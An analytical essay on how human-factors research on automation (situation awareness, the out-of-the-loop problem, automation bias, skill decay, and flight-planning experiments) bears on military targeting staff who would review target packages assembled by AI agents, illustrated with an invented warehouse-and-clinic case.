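# Loss of situation awareness when targeting staff review packages assembled by AI agents instead of building them

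## What targeting staff do, and what changes when agents assemble the package

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. Before a commander approves an attack, the targeting staff (analysts, planners, legal advisers and other officers) put together a target package. This file sets out what the proposed target is, the evidence for that, where it is, how much harm an attack would probably do to civilians, and which weapon the staff propose. Armed forces already use AI for parts of this work. The US military, for example, uses its Maven Smart System. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, could do most of the rest by searching the databases, selecting the evidence and writing it up. The staff would then review the package instead of building it.

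Research on automation gives reason to worry about that exchange. People who monitor a machine often understand the situation less well and notice failures later than people who do the task themselves, and they have trouble taking over from the machine. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who monitor often lose skill as well. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, though, so it may not fully apply to reviewing a file.

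### From a report to an approved target

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Staff build the package in the second and third phases and present it to the commander in the fourth. They have more time to do this in deliberate targeting, which covers targets they know about and plan for in advance, than in dynamic targeting, which covers targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours.

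Take an invented case. An informant reports that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds missiles. A clinic stands forty metres away.

Intelligence analysts start by finding the building in satellite images, intercepted calls and other reports. They then have to show that it is a missile store and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. In the US system, the component commands under the joint commander do much of this and nominate targets upwards, while the joint intelligence staff set priorities for collection and analysis. The work goes into an electronic target folder, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish standards and a sample checklist. Intelligence agencies outside the command, among them the CIA and the National Security Agency, then vet the folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that the folder needs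 at least a minimal entry on collateral damage before this vetting.

Other staff deal with the clinic. Militaries keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools, and somebody has to check the area around the warehouse against it. The list is reliable only if people maintain it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), which later versions have replaced, had separate procedures for nominating a site, verifying it and changing its status. Civil-military staff advise on the protection of civilians and protected sites.

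Analysts with a special qualification then estimate civilian harm. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course that teaches five levels of analysis, from an initial look to a casualty estimate, and includes about twelve hours of practical exercises. Students must score 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either must repeat the whole course. They take the practical exam with an electronic worksheet or a calculator. The lesson on automated estimation comes after both exams and does not count towards them, so analysts qualify by showing they can make the estimate nearly by hand. Analysts already use software on the job, but US Central Command stressed in an email quoted by Defense Daily that its tools need direct input from trained analysts.

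The choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm depend on each other. Planners match a munition to the target, but a smaller warhead or a different aimpoint may spare a nearby clinic, so the analyst has to revise the estimate. A military lawyer (in the US, the staff judge advocate) advises on the rules of engagement and the law of war, which prohibits an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commander or a delegate approves or rejects the target.

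### What the builder learns and the reviewer does not

Suppose one analyst builds the warehouse package by hand. She pulls five satellite images and rejects two, one because of cloud and the other because it shows a similar roof two streets away. A third shows trucks at the loading door, but a plumbing wholesaler used the building until last year, and trucks came then too. A second informant says the crates left on Thursday. She cannot reconcile the two informants' accounts, so she writes "probable" where she had meant to write "confirmed". Then she opens the clinic's entry on the no-strike list. The position is right, but the entry is 26 months old and describes a day clinic that is empty after eight in the evening. Last week's image shows two long tents in the yard, so she calls the civil-military staff to ask whether patients now stay overnight.

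Very little of this has to be in the package. She knows it anyway, so she can answer if the lawyer asks how sure she is about the clinic.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical scenario in which agents combine intercepts, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target seems about to move, she has the system work out new options using aircraft already in the area. It proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a revised collateral damage estimate for the officers and the lawyer to weigh. People still make real choices in this scenario, but they choose among products the system has already finished.

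The reviewer would open a file that identifies the warehouse as a missile store with high confidence. It shows three images and one informant's report, gives the coordinates, lists the clinic as unoccupied after 20:00, and recommends a strike at 02:00, with few or no civilian casualties expected. Every sentence links to a source. The second informant appears in an annex, if the agent included him. The reviewer has to click twice to see how old the clinic's entry is.

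Commanders and lawyers have always reviewed packages that other people built, but they could question the builder in person and hear any hesitation. If an agent builds the package, the analyst becomes a reviewer too, and there may be nobody on the staff who has seen the rejected images. However, an agent could log every search and every discarded source, which a tired analyst will not do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such logs kept. A reviewer with the log could find out more than analyst-built packages ever contained, provided that she reads it and can tell which of several hundred entries matter.

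### Situation awareness

The person who builds a targeting package has what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which a reviewer may lack. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley repeated the definition she had published in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

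In the warehouse case, a level 1 fact is that the clinic's entry is 26 months old. At level 2, the analyst understands that the entry cannot show who sleeps at the clinic now, so the low casualty estimate for a night strike is unsupported. At level 3, the analyst projects that, if the tents are a ward, patients will be in them at 02:00 tomorrow.

The agent's file gives the reviewer conclusions at the two upper levels ("unoccupied", "few or no casualties") without making her work through the facts at the lowest level. She can repeat the conclusions correctly and still not know what would make them false. Endsley lists several reasons why automation has this effect on pilots, including that it changes the feedback they get and makes them process information passively instead of actively. Endsley also points out that a pilot must keep track of the state of both the aircraft and the automation.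 Likewise, the reviewer must keep track of what is on the ground at the warehouse, what the agent looked at and what it left out.

### How much of the job the agent does

"A human approves every target" describes only one part of the process. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a more exact way to describe who does what. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from none to complete. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-step scale. At the first step, the computer gives no help. Over the next three, it offers a full set of options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person agrees, and at the tenth, it decides and acts without regard to the person. Stage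 and level together make up the degree of automation.

Here is where the warehouse agent would fall:

| Stage | What the agent does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Searches for and selects images, reports and records | Set the task, open a source if they choose |
| Analysing | Identifies and locates the building, estimates civilian harm | Check the findings |
| Deciding | Ranks targets, suggests a weapon and a time (third or fourth step of ten) | Choose, advise on the law, approve |
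| Acting | Nothing | Carry out the strike |

Automation is heavy in the top rows of the table and light in the bottom rows, which policy has mostly addressed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets, on the presumption that these leave human judgment intact. The model does not support that presumption. Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers judge each combination of stage and level first by its effects on people (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill), and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

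### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation can undermine the person who backs it up predates this software. Bainbridge argued for it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from flight decks. The paper reports no experiment of its own. She begins by observing that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

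Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill if they don't use it. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at running the process. Knowledge also depends on use, because people readily retrieve what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on skills their monitors had gained by running the process by hand, which later generations would not have done.

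She treated knowledge of the current situation as a separate matter. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who is monitoring the process and has to act at once lacks that feel and must decide on minimal information.

Nobody can keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for much longer than half an hour. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer does decide better or faster than the operator, which is why the company installed it, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the automation that works best may need the largest investment in operator training, because it gives operators the least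 practice.

Much of Bainbridge's argument applies to targeting staff. An analyst who has never had to choose between two informants will have learned little about how informants can be wrong. When an agent has gone through four thousand documents, the reviewer is left to judge whether its summary looks acceptable. A trial with today's analysts would probably make the arrangement look better than it is, because they learned by building packages, and Bainbridge made the same point about the first plants. The argument applies less well to deliberate targeting. A refinery keeps running while the operator thinks, but a reviewer can often put the file aside and open the clinic's entry, and checking a date is not an impossible task. In dynamic targeting, where the missiles may already be on a truck, the reviewer's position is closer to that of Bainbridge's operator.

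*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reaches Bainbridge's training irony through an economic model of an organization that pays to keep its human checkers in practice alongside an automated one. The better the automated checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is running, so the organization pays for less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. When the checker first fails, the organization with the better checker catches 21.5 percent of errors, while the one with the poorer checker catches 75.0 percent. Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they are not measurements. The model adds to Bainbridge's account by showing that skill can be lost even when managers are neither careless nor short-sighted. They foresee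 the loss and accept it because doing so is cheaper on average.

### Three reviewers who approve the same mistake

Suppose the tents are a hospital ward, and the reviewer approves the strike at 02:00. She may have done so for any of three reasons, which people often group together as "human oversight".

The reviewer may not have followed the situation. She can read a no-strike entry as well as anyone and would have objected at once if she had known this one was 26 months old, but she only saw the file at the end. An hour with the raw material would have shown her the entry's age.

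Or she may have deferred to the agent. The date was on the screen and she had the hour to check it, but she did not look because the last two hundred packages had been sound. Researchers call it complacency when people check automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the related error of following a machine's wrong advice, or of missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. No staff can re-examine everything, so checking less is not in itself a fault, but it becomes one when a lapse could do as much harm as it could here.

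Another possibility is that her skill had decayed. She opened the entry, saw the date and looked at last week's image, but did not recognise the tents because she had not interpreted an image unaided for two years. Neither more time nor a warning to be sceptical would have helped her.

Gan and Gan draw this same distinction, and their model covers only the loss of skill. Endsley instead splits the out-of-the-loop problem into loss of skills and loss of situation awareness, and puts complacency under the latter. That makes sense as a causal claim, since people who stop checking soon lose awareness of the situation. A reviewer who rarely opens the sources also gets no practice in reading them, so over a few years one person could pass through complacency, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill.

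Loss of situation awareness, deference to the agent, and decay of skill still call for different tests. To test situation awareness, a tester can take the file away and question the reviewer about the situation it describes, much as Endsley and a colleague questioned people in a 1995 navigation experiment. To test for deference, the tester can plant an error that the reviewer is known to be able to catch and see whether she lets it through. To test for decay of skill, the tester must have her build a package from the images and reports without the agent, then compare the result with what she could do before. A staff that runs only the planted-error test will learn that its reviewers miss things. But if it has not first established what they can do unaided, it may order a refresher course for people who had the skill but needed the second informant's report.

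## The 1995 navigation experiment that measured the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch lose their feel for the process. Endsley and Esin Kiris, a colleague at Texas Tech University, tried to measure that loss in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people make navigation decisions with differing amounts of help from a computer, then took the help away. They wanted to know how well people had understood the situation and how quickly they could carry on alone.

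### Five ways to choose a road

The decisions concerned car journeys. The help came from a simulated expert system, a program that applies stored rules to the facts of a case and recommends an answer. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, had already used car decisions to study how such a program should display its confidence, and one of their examples gives an idea of the scale. A driver on the edge of town is running late and can afford only four gallons of fuel. The choices are:

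| Road | Fuel | Time | Program's probability that it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

Someone working alone has to notice that 4.2 is more than four, rule out the freeway and choose the faster of the two remaining roads, but someone who sees "63%" can click on the right road without comparing anything.

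The 1995 experiment had five levels of control. At the first, participants decided without help. At the second, the program recommended a route and the participant decided. At the third, the program chose a route but needed the participant's consent, and at the fourth, it went ahead unless the participant vetoed its choice. At the fifth, full automation, the program decided everything and the participant watched. After a series of decisions, the program stopped working. The participants learned that it had failed and had to decide for themselves.

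Endsley and Kiris timed people's decisions and questioned them about the situations they had been dealing with. Some questions covered the facts (level 1 of situation awareness), and others covered what the facts meant for the journey (level 2). They also asked how confident people were. Confidence is hard to interpret here because it depends on more than what a person knows. In the 1993 study, people's confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, varied with how the program displayed its probabilities.

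People who had let the program decide understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once it was unavailable. The loss of understanding was greatest under full automation and smaller when people kept some control. Only level 2 situation awareness, the understanding of what the facts mean, declined. People who had watched the program decide could still report the facts about as well as those who had made the decisions themselves.

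People in the navigation experiment had the facts on the screen but failed to draw the conclusions, whereas the warehouse reviewer gets the conclusions without the facts. The experiment may therefore understate the problem for targeting staff, who could lose level 1 awareness as well. Endsley and Kiris had described that risk in their fighter study. A pilot who reads a sensor directly knows how far to trust it, but an expert system that combines several sensors hides where each piece of data came from. Similarly, an analyst who reads a summary of two informants' reports may never learn that one of them is usually wrong about dates.

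### Why watching might be worse than doing

The 1995 paper discussed three explanations. One was reduced vigilance, because people who trust the machine and have nothing to do stop paying attention. Another was changed feedback, because automation can remove signals that people had relied on to know what was going on. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet.

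The remaining explanation was passive processing. People process information actively when they have to select, compare and use it, and passively when they watch someone or something else do so. Kaber and Endsley describe the passive role as observing another controller's actions and agreeing or disagreeing with them, which is close to what a package reviewer does.

Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause, and the pattern of answers supports them. If the watchers' attention had wandered, they should have missed some of the facts, but their level 1 awareness did not drop. Changed feedback also seems an unlikely cause, since everyone could see the facts of each decision. But the watchers had not worked through those facts to make a choice.

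This argument works by elimination, however, and at least one other explanation remains. People at the manual level had been making unaided decisions all along, while those at full automation had made none, so some of the delay after the failure may have come from lack of practice. In that case, the delay reflected a skill people had not yet acquired as well as the loss of awareness the experiment was designed to find. The paper showed that low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

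### The generation effect

Research on memory offers a more specific account of why doing a task should beat watching it. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf gave students pairs of words connected by a rule, such as synonyms or opposites. In one condition the students read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". In the other they saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to produce the second word. Across five experiments, students remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read. This held whether they had to recognise the words or recall them. Producing the second word did little or nothing to improve memory for the cue word, which students read in both conditions.

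In the navigation experiment, the fuel figures are like the cue word because everyone reads them. "The freeway costs too much" is like the second word, which some people produce for themselves and others never do. Given the generation effect, we would expect what Endsley and Kiris found, a loss of level 2 situation awareness with level 1 intact.

Forgetting could account for much of the difference in people's answers, because questions asked afterwards test memory as well as understanding. A watcher may have understood at the time why the highway was best and then forgotten it. Forgetting explains the slow decisions less well, since a new choice of road comes with new figures and there is little to remember from the last one.

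The generation effect gives a reason to think that builders know their packages well, but not that their packages are more accurate than an agent's. An analyst who wrongly decides that the wholesaler's trucks are carrying missiles will probably remember that conclusion better than one she had read in a file, and she may defend it harder. Remembering word pairs is also very different from knowing a forty-page file, so the later studies of people who read AI summaries are a closer comparison.

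### Ten levels and an awkward result

Endsley and Kaber studied the question with a task that continued whether or not the operator acted. Their *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with thirty students, evidently the same one they had outlined for process engineers two years earlier. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

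Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed over full manual control three times, at random moments, for one minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, has the advantage that people answer in the middle of the task.

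The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which differed in who drew up the options, who chose among them and who carried out the choice. The last two columns summarise the results that Kaber and Endsley report for comprehension and for recovery after a failure:

| Level | Draws up options | Chooses | Carries out | Comprehension | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Poorer | |
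| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Poorer | |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Poorer | Worse |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Poorer | |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Poorer | |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Better | |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Poorer | |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Better | Worse |
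| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better | |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better | |

In batch processing, the student worked out a strategy and queued up boxes, and the computer eliminated them in turn. While the automation worked, students at this level and at action support dealt with more boxes than anyone else. But when it stopped, those using batch processing were slow to take control and got less done afterwards. Kaber and Endsley suggest that they were concentrating on boxes further down the queue and overlooked what was happening at the time.

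Those students recovered badly even though they had made the plan and chosen every box in it, so active processing does not guarantee a quick recovery. They had not carried out the plan themselves, and the 1999 paper concludes that people recover worse when automation removes them from that part of the task.

The comprehension column conflicts with the 1995 experiment, where full automation produced the poorest understanding. These students understood the task's priorities and progress better when they did not have to make the choices alone, even under full automation, where they did nothing. At level 8 they understood more but recovered worse, so the link between awareness and recovery that Endsley and Kiris reported does not hold there either.

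Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload. Students who had to watch the screen, think of strategies and choose among them had little time left to look at the moving boxes. That would also explain why the two experiments disagree. Choosing a road teaches a person something about the roads, and little else in the 1995 task competed for people's attention. If this is right, automation should reduce awareness when people have time to think and may increase it when they are overloaded. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and neither experiment tested it by varying the load while keeping the task the same.

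This predicts that staff doing deliberate targeting, who have days to build a package, would have the most understanding to lose by handing the work over. Staff doing dynamic targeting, who have twenty minutes and five screens to monitor, might understand more with an agent's help than without it, but they would still struggle if the agent stopped working.

Of the ten levels, the rigid system is most like an agent-assembled package, because the computer draws up the options and the person picks one. Students at that level let very few boxes reach the centre, so an organisation that counted only the boxes would have judged the system a success. But those students were also in the group with poorer comprehension.

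All of these comparisons rest on little data. Thirty students completed two awareness trials each, which gives six trials per level if the experimenters spread them evenly over the ten levels. The contrast between the levels with better and poorer comprehension deserves some weight because it pools many trials, but the position of any single row does not. The later meta-analysis of 18 experiments is a better guide to the average effect than either study.

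Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) then tested five levels of automation with a simulated remote-controlled robot that handled nuclear material. Higher automation improved performance and lowered workload while everything worked. Operators who kept more of the task were more aware of the situation and did better when they had to take over. This is closer to the 1995 result and suggests the result with the boxes may be the exception. But operators controlled both the robot and the boxes from moment to moment, which targeting staff don't do with a target package.

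### How much of this applies to a reviewer

Participants in the navigation experiment were told when the expert system failed, which limits what the experiment can show about targeting more than anything else in its design. In her talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley lists two difficulties for someone out of the loop: detecting that the system has failed and working out what state things are in. The participants only had to work out the state. If an agent leaves the second informant out of the warehouse package, nobody tells the reviewer, and the package is as fluent and has as many links as it did the day before.

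The experiment provides no detection rate because it contained no hidden error to detect. The performance loss it found was a delay, which matters in dynamic targeting, but in deliberate targeting the concern is whether the reviewer approves a wrong package.

The participants were also novices. An experienced analyst might lose less by not building the package, because she might see at once in the clinic's entry what a student would have to work out. But she also has more to lose, because she would have learned more by building it. The 1993 study does show that experience matters, since its 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students used the program's confidence information differently. In one task, they chose which aircraft to attack, with advice from a simulated expert system whose rules came from ten experienced fighter pilots. Both groups decided fastest when the program gave its confidence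 as high, medium or low instead of as a percentage. The experimenters wanted fast decisions for a cockpit, but a package reviewer may need something that slows her down.

The students with the boxes also spent only forty minutes on the task, including six minutes under manual control after a failure. That is too little time to develop the trust that comes from two hundred sound packages, or to forget how to read a satellite image. This makes it easier to tell the three reviewers of the warehouse package apart, because years of disuse did not cause the problems in these experiments and long habit cannot have contributed much. The experiments show that some loss of understanding can appear almost immediately, but not how large it would be after a year.

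### Is situation awareness an explanation?

Some researchers object to the concept of situation awareness itself. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argue that their field has adopted everyday notions and treated them as scientific explanations. Suppose investigators say a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness, but their only evidence of the loss is that the crew flew into the hill. That explanation is just another name for the accident, and since it would fit any accident equally well, no evidence could count against it. Their main example is complacency, but they mean the criticism to cover situation awareness too. They also complain that people stretch such terms to cases they were never meant for.

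Writers on driving have also used the phrase "out of the loop" liberally, according to Merat (2019), which summarises the discussions of a working group on vehicle automation with members from Europe, North America and Japan. The group set out to define the phrase precisely.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it separately, because they can compare a person's answers with the true state of the world. A pilot can know exactly where a hill is and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, or have no idea where it is and be safe as long as the autopilot works. Wickens also called the concept viable and important in *Situation Awareness* (2008), a review of Endsley's articles and the research that followed them,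 but this is not an independent opinion because he co-wrote the reply.

Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity is right about much accident investigation, where the only evidence of what the crew knew is what they did, but it is weaker against these experiments. Endsley and Kiris asked questions that had correct answers and timed the decisions separately, so the two measures could have disagreed. The measures did disagree in the experiment with the boxes, where the students at level 8 understood more but recovered worse. That could not have happened if the concept were circular, but it also makes it harder to say that low awareness is what slows people down when automation fails.

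Anyone who questions targeting staff about a package would likewise have to record their answers before knowing whether the package was sound.

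## Flight planners who were given a route instead of drawing one

A package reviewer has to find out for herself whether the machine has gone wrong, unlike the people in the navigation experiment. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) put airline pilots in much the same position in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. A computer prepared a complete route around a storm, and the pilot could accept it, change it or draw another. In one of the four cases the computer's route was poor, and nobody told the pilots.

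### Three versions of one planning tool

En-route planning means changing the route of an aircraft that is already in the air, usually because of weather. The planner weighs safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, and relies partly on forecasts that may be wrong. Thirty pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, took part in the study. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program.

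Pilots with the sketching version drew a route by clicking on successive navigation points on a map, and the computer filled in the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. Pilots with the request version could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions, but each case opened with a suggested route on the map. The computer had chosen that route to avoid all predicted turbulence and rain.

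All thirty pilots had the same weather maps. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. The pilots talked aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow much of their reasoning.

The researchers knew of a weakness in the computer. It treated the forecast as certain, so it would route an aircraft close to a storm if the forecast put the storm elsewhere. Researchers call software brittle when it works well in the situations its designers foresaw but fails in others.

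The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group.

| Storm | What the pilots did | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Chose the more efficient northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | Worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
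| 3 | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The second storm shows why an airline would want the computer's help. The cell to the south looked smaller, and four of the ten sketching pilots went that way. Three of the ten never opened the wind map, so they missed the headwinds there. The southern routes used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Every route that pilots chose in the first, second and fourth cases was acceptable, whichever version of the program they had. Pilots liked the program, and one said, "It's like delegating responsibility."

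### The storm where the computer was wrong

The third flight went from Cheyenne to San Antonio, through thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer's route passed to the east, between two severe storms that could have merged, and very close to the forecast position of another. A western route was better, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third.

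One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three who used the request version and four who used the automatic version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, describes this as "four times as many pilots", which is correct but compares four people with one. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for the difference. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least this wide would occur about three times in ten if the version made no difference. Layton and colleagues also wrote that the design had induced 40 percent of pilots to choose a poor plan. That overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same plan without any suggestion.

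The first storm provides firmer evidence. The computer's route was reasonable, so nobody made a mistake by taking it. But 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took it. Of the ten who drew their own, two chose the same route and six kept farther from the storm. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. A finished plan clearly changed what pilots chose, but the evidence that it made them choose worse comes from a handful of people.

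### How a finished route changes the way people read the weather

Layton and colleagues traced the difference in the first case to a single navigation point, where a pilot drawing a northern route had to decide whether to turn south towards the destination or stay north for another leg. He enlarged that part of the map, saw that the southern leg ran close to the storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One sketching pilot talked about what he would do "if the system moved further north". Most of the sketching pilots took the longer leg.

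Pilots who received a whole route never faced that choice. Most looked at the route on the map of the entire country, often without displaying the airways, and it looked fine. One selected it after noting that it met the limits he had set, that the flight was shorter and that he would land with plenty of fuel. He said nothing to show that he had considered whether the forecast might be wrong.

Pilots in both groups could open the same maps, but only those drawing the route had a reason to look closely at the place where it might fail. Similarly, an analyst building the warehouse package has to write down whether the clinic is occupied at night. She needs a source for that sentence, so she opens the entry and sees that it is 26 months old. A reviewer who reads "unoccupied after 20:00" can check the same entry, but because the sentence is already written, she doesn't need to open the entry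 to find a source.

The researchers overlooked the same thing. Before the experiment, they predicted that pilots with a suggested route would think less about uncertainty, but they did not notice that this applied to the first storm. They wrote that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots with the automatic version. If people who know exactly how a program fails can miss a case of it, a general briefing on an agent's weaknesses probably won't be enough for the staff who review its packages.

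In the third case, the suggested route affected a later step. Several pilots with the automatic version noted the eastern route, then worked out a western one by sketching it or relaxing the limits. They opened the display of predicted turbulence, saw moderate turbulence near the end of the western route, and rejected that route. Seeing no other plausible option, they went back to the eastern one.

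These pilots held the two routes to different standards. They rejected the western route over a single drawback but accepted the eastern route by default. They checked the eastern route on a display of predicted turbulence, which was bound to show it as clear because the computer had picked it to avoid that turbulence. To find what was wrong with the route, a pilot had to ask how far to trust the prediction.

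A package reviewer could make the same mistake even if she works hard. She might wonder whether the plumbing wholesaler still uses the warehouse, look through the agent's three images, see no pipes and drop the idea. She is then left with the agent's conclusion that the warehouse is a missile store, which she has never tested in the same way. If the agent selected those images because they fitted a missile store, she learns little by looking at them again.

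### Pilots who looked and still accepted the route

All thirty pilots looked at the radar in the third case, and the automatic group examined more alternatives than either of the other groups. Nine of its ten pilots worked out routes in more than one direction. That count somewhat overstates their effort, because the computer had already drawn one route and they needed to add only one more. Even so, the result contradicts the simplest account of automation bias, in which people see an answer and stop working.

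A finished plan does not always narrow the search for alternatives. In the first case, none of the automatic group worked out a southern route, but in the third, where the weather was obviously difficult, nearly all of them looked at alternatives. Four still chose the computer's route. When a problem looks hard, the danger seems to lie more in how people compare alternatives than in how many they examine. These pilots would have scored well in an organisation that counts how often its reviewers open sources or consider other explanations.

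Lack of skill does not explain the result either. The researchers found no relation between how well pilots did and how much flying experience they had. One pilot with the automatic version accepted the eastern route and then said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western one. So did the sketching pilot who had chosen the eastern route. Both could recognise the better plan once they stepped back from the work, which a pilot who had lost the skill could not have done. (Whether pilots lose flight-planning skill over years of automation is a separate matter, which the evidence on airline pilots covers.)

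Two of the three ways in which the reviewer of the warehouse package could fail occurred together here. The pilots followed wrong advice, which is automation bias by definition. Many of them had also perceived the storms and the forecast without projecting what the storms might do if the forecast was off, which is a loss of situation awareness at level 3. A planted-error test would record only the automation bias, and a commander who read the score might tell the reviewers to be more suspicious of the agent. Layton and colleagues considered labels such as "overreliance" too shallow to guide a designer, because they do not identify which thought the pilot failed to have or what on the screen would have prompted it.

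Trust may still have played a part. All the pilots saw the cases in the same order, so those with the automatic version had received two sound routes before the poor one. Two is not many, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from the effect of seeing a route first.

Drawing the route by hand did not guarantee a good one. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking each leg to stay clear of the nearest storm, and never compared east with west as a whole. Another flew east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. These two cases support Layton and colleagues' conclusion that the advice to avoid automation in order to keep people involved is too simple.

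### The same experiment with dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, so their work is closer than a pilot's to that of targeting staff. The same group ran the experiment they had used with pilots on 27 dispatchers and described it in a separate report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) considered the results for pilots and dispatchers together. They concluded that a recommendation shown while people are still working out what the problem is affects how they assess the situation.

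This matters for the order in which a reviewer sees things. If a recommendation affected only the final choice, an officer could read the package, form a view of the warehouse and then guard against being swayed by the recommended strike. But if it also affects how she understands the situation, she cannot correct for it so easily, because she is judging the recommendation using an understanding it helped to form.

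Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, who study military planning software, read the 1997 results as mixed. They say the tool improved average performance at finding fuel-efficient routes but occasionally made some people do worse when it was brittle. That is a fair description, though an average would hide the cases where people did worse. An airline that measured fuel over a year would probably see a gain, and a single flight between two severe storms would hardly change that figure.

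### Designs that give the answer later, or not at all

Layton and colleagues proposed several remedies. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. It could warn when a route passes too near a developing problem. Flight crews and dispatchers could check each other's proposed routes. The researchers had not tested any of these remedies, and they warned that people might fixate on the routes the computer offered and overlook a better one.

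The first of these ideas would carry over to targeting fairly directly. An agent could prepare the strongest case that the warehouse holds missiles and the strongest case that it is still a plumbing business, and leave the choice to the analyst. She would have to look for evidence that distinguishes the two. But the agent would still have chosen the two cases, and she might never think of a third.

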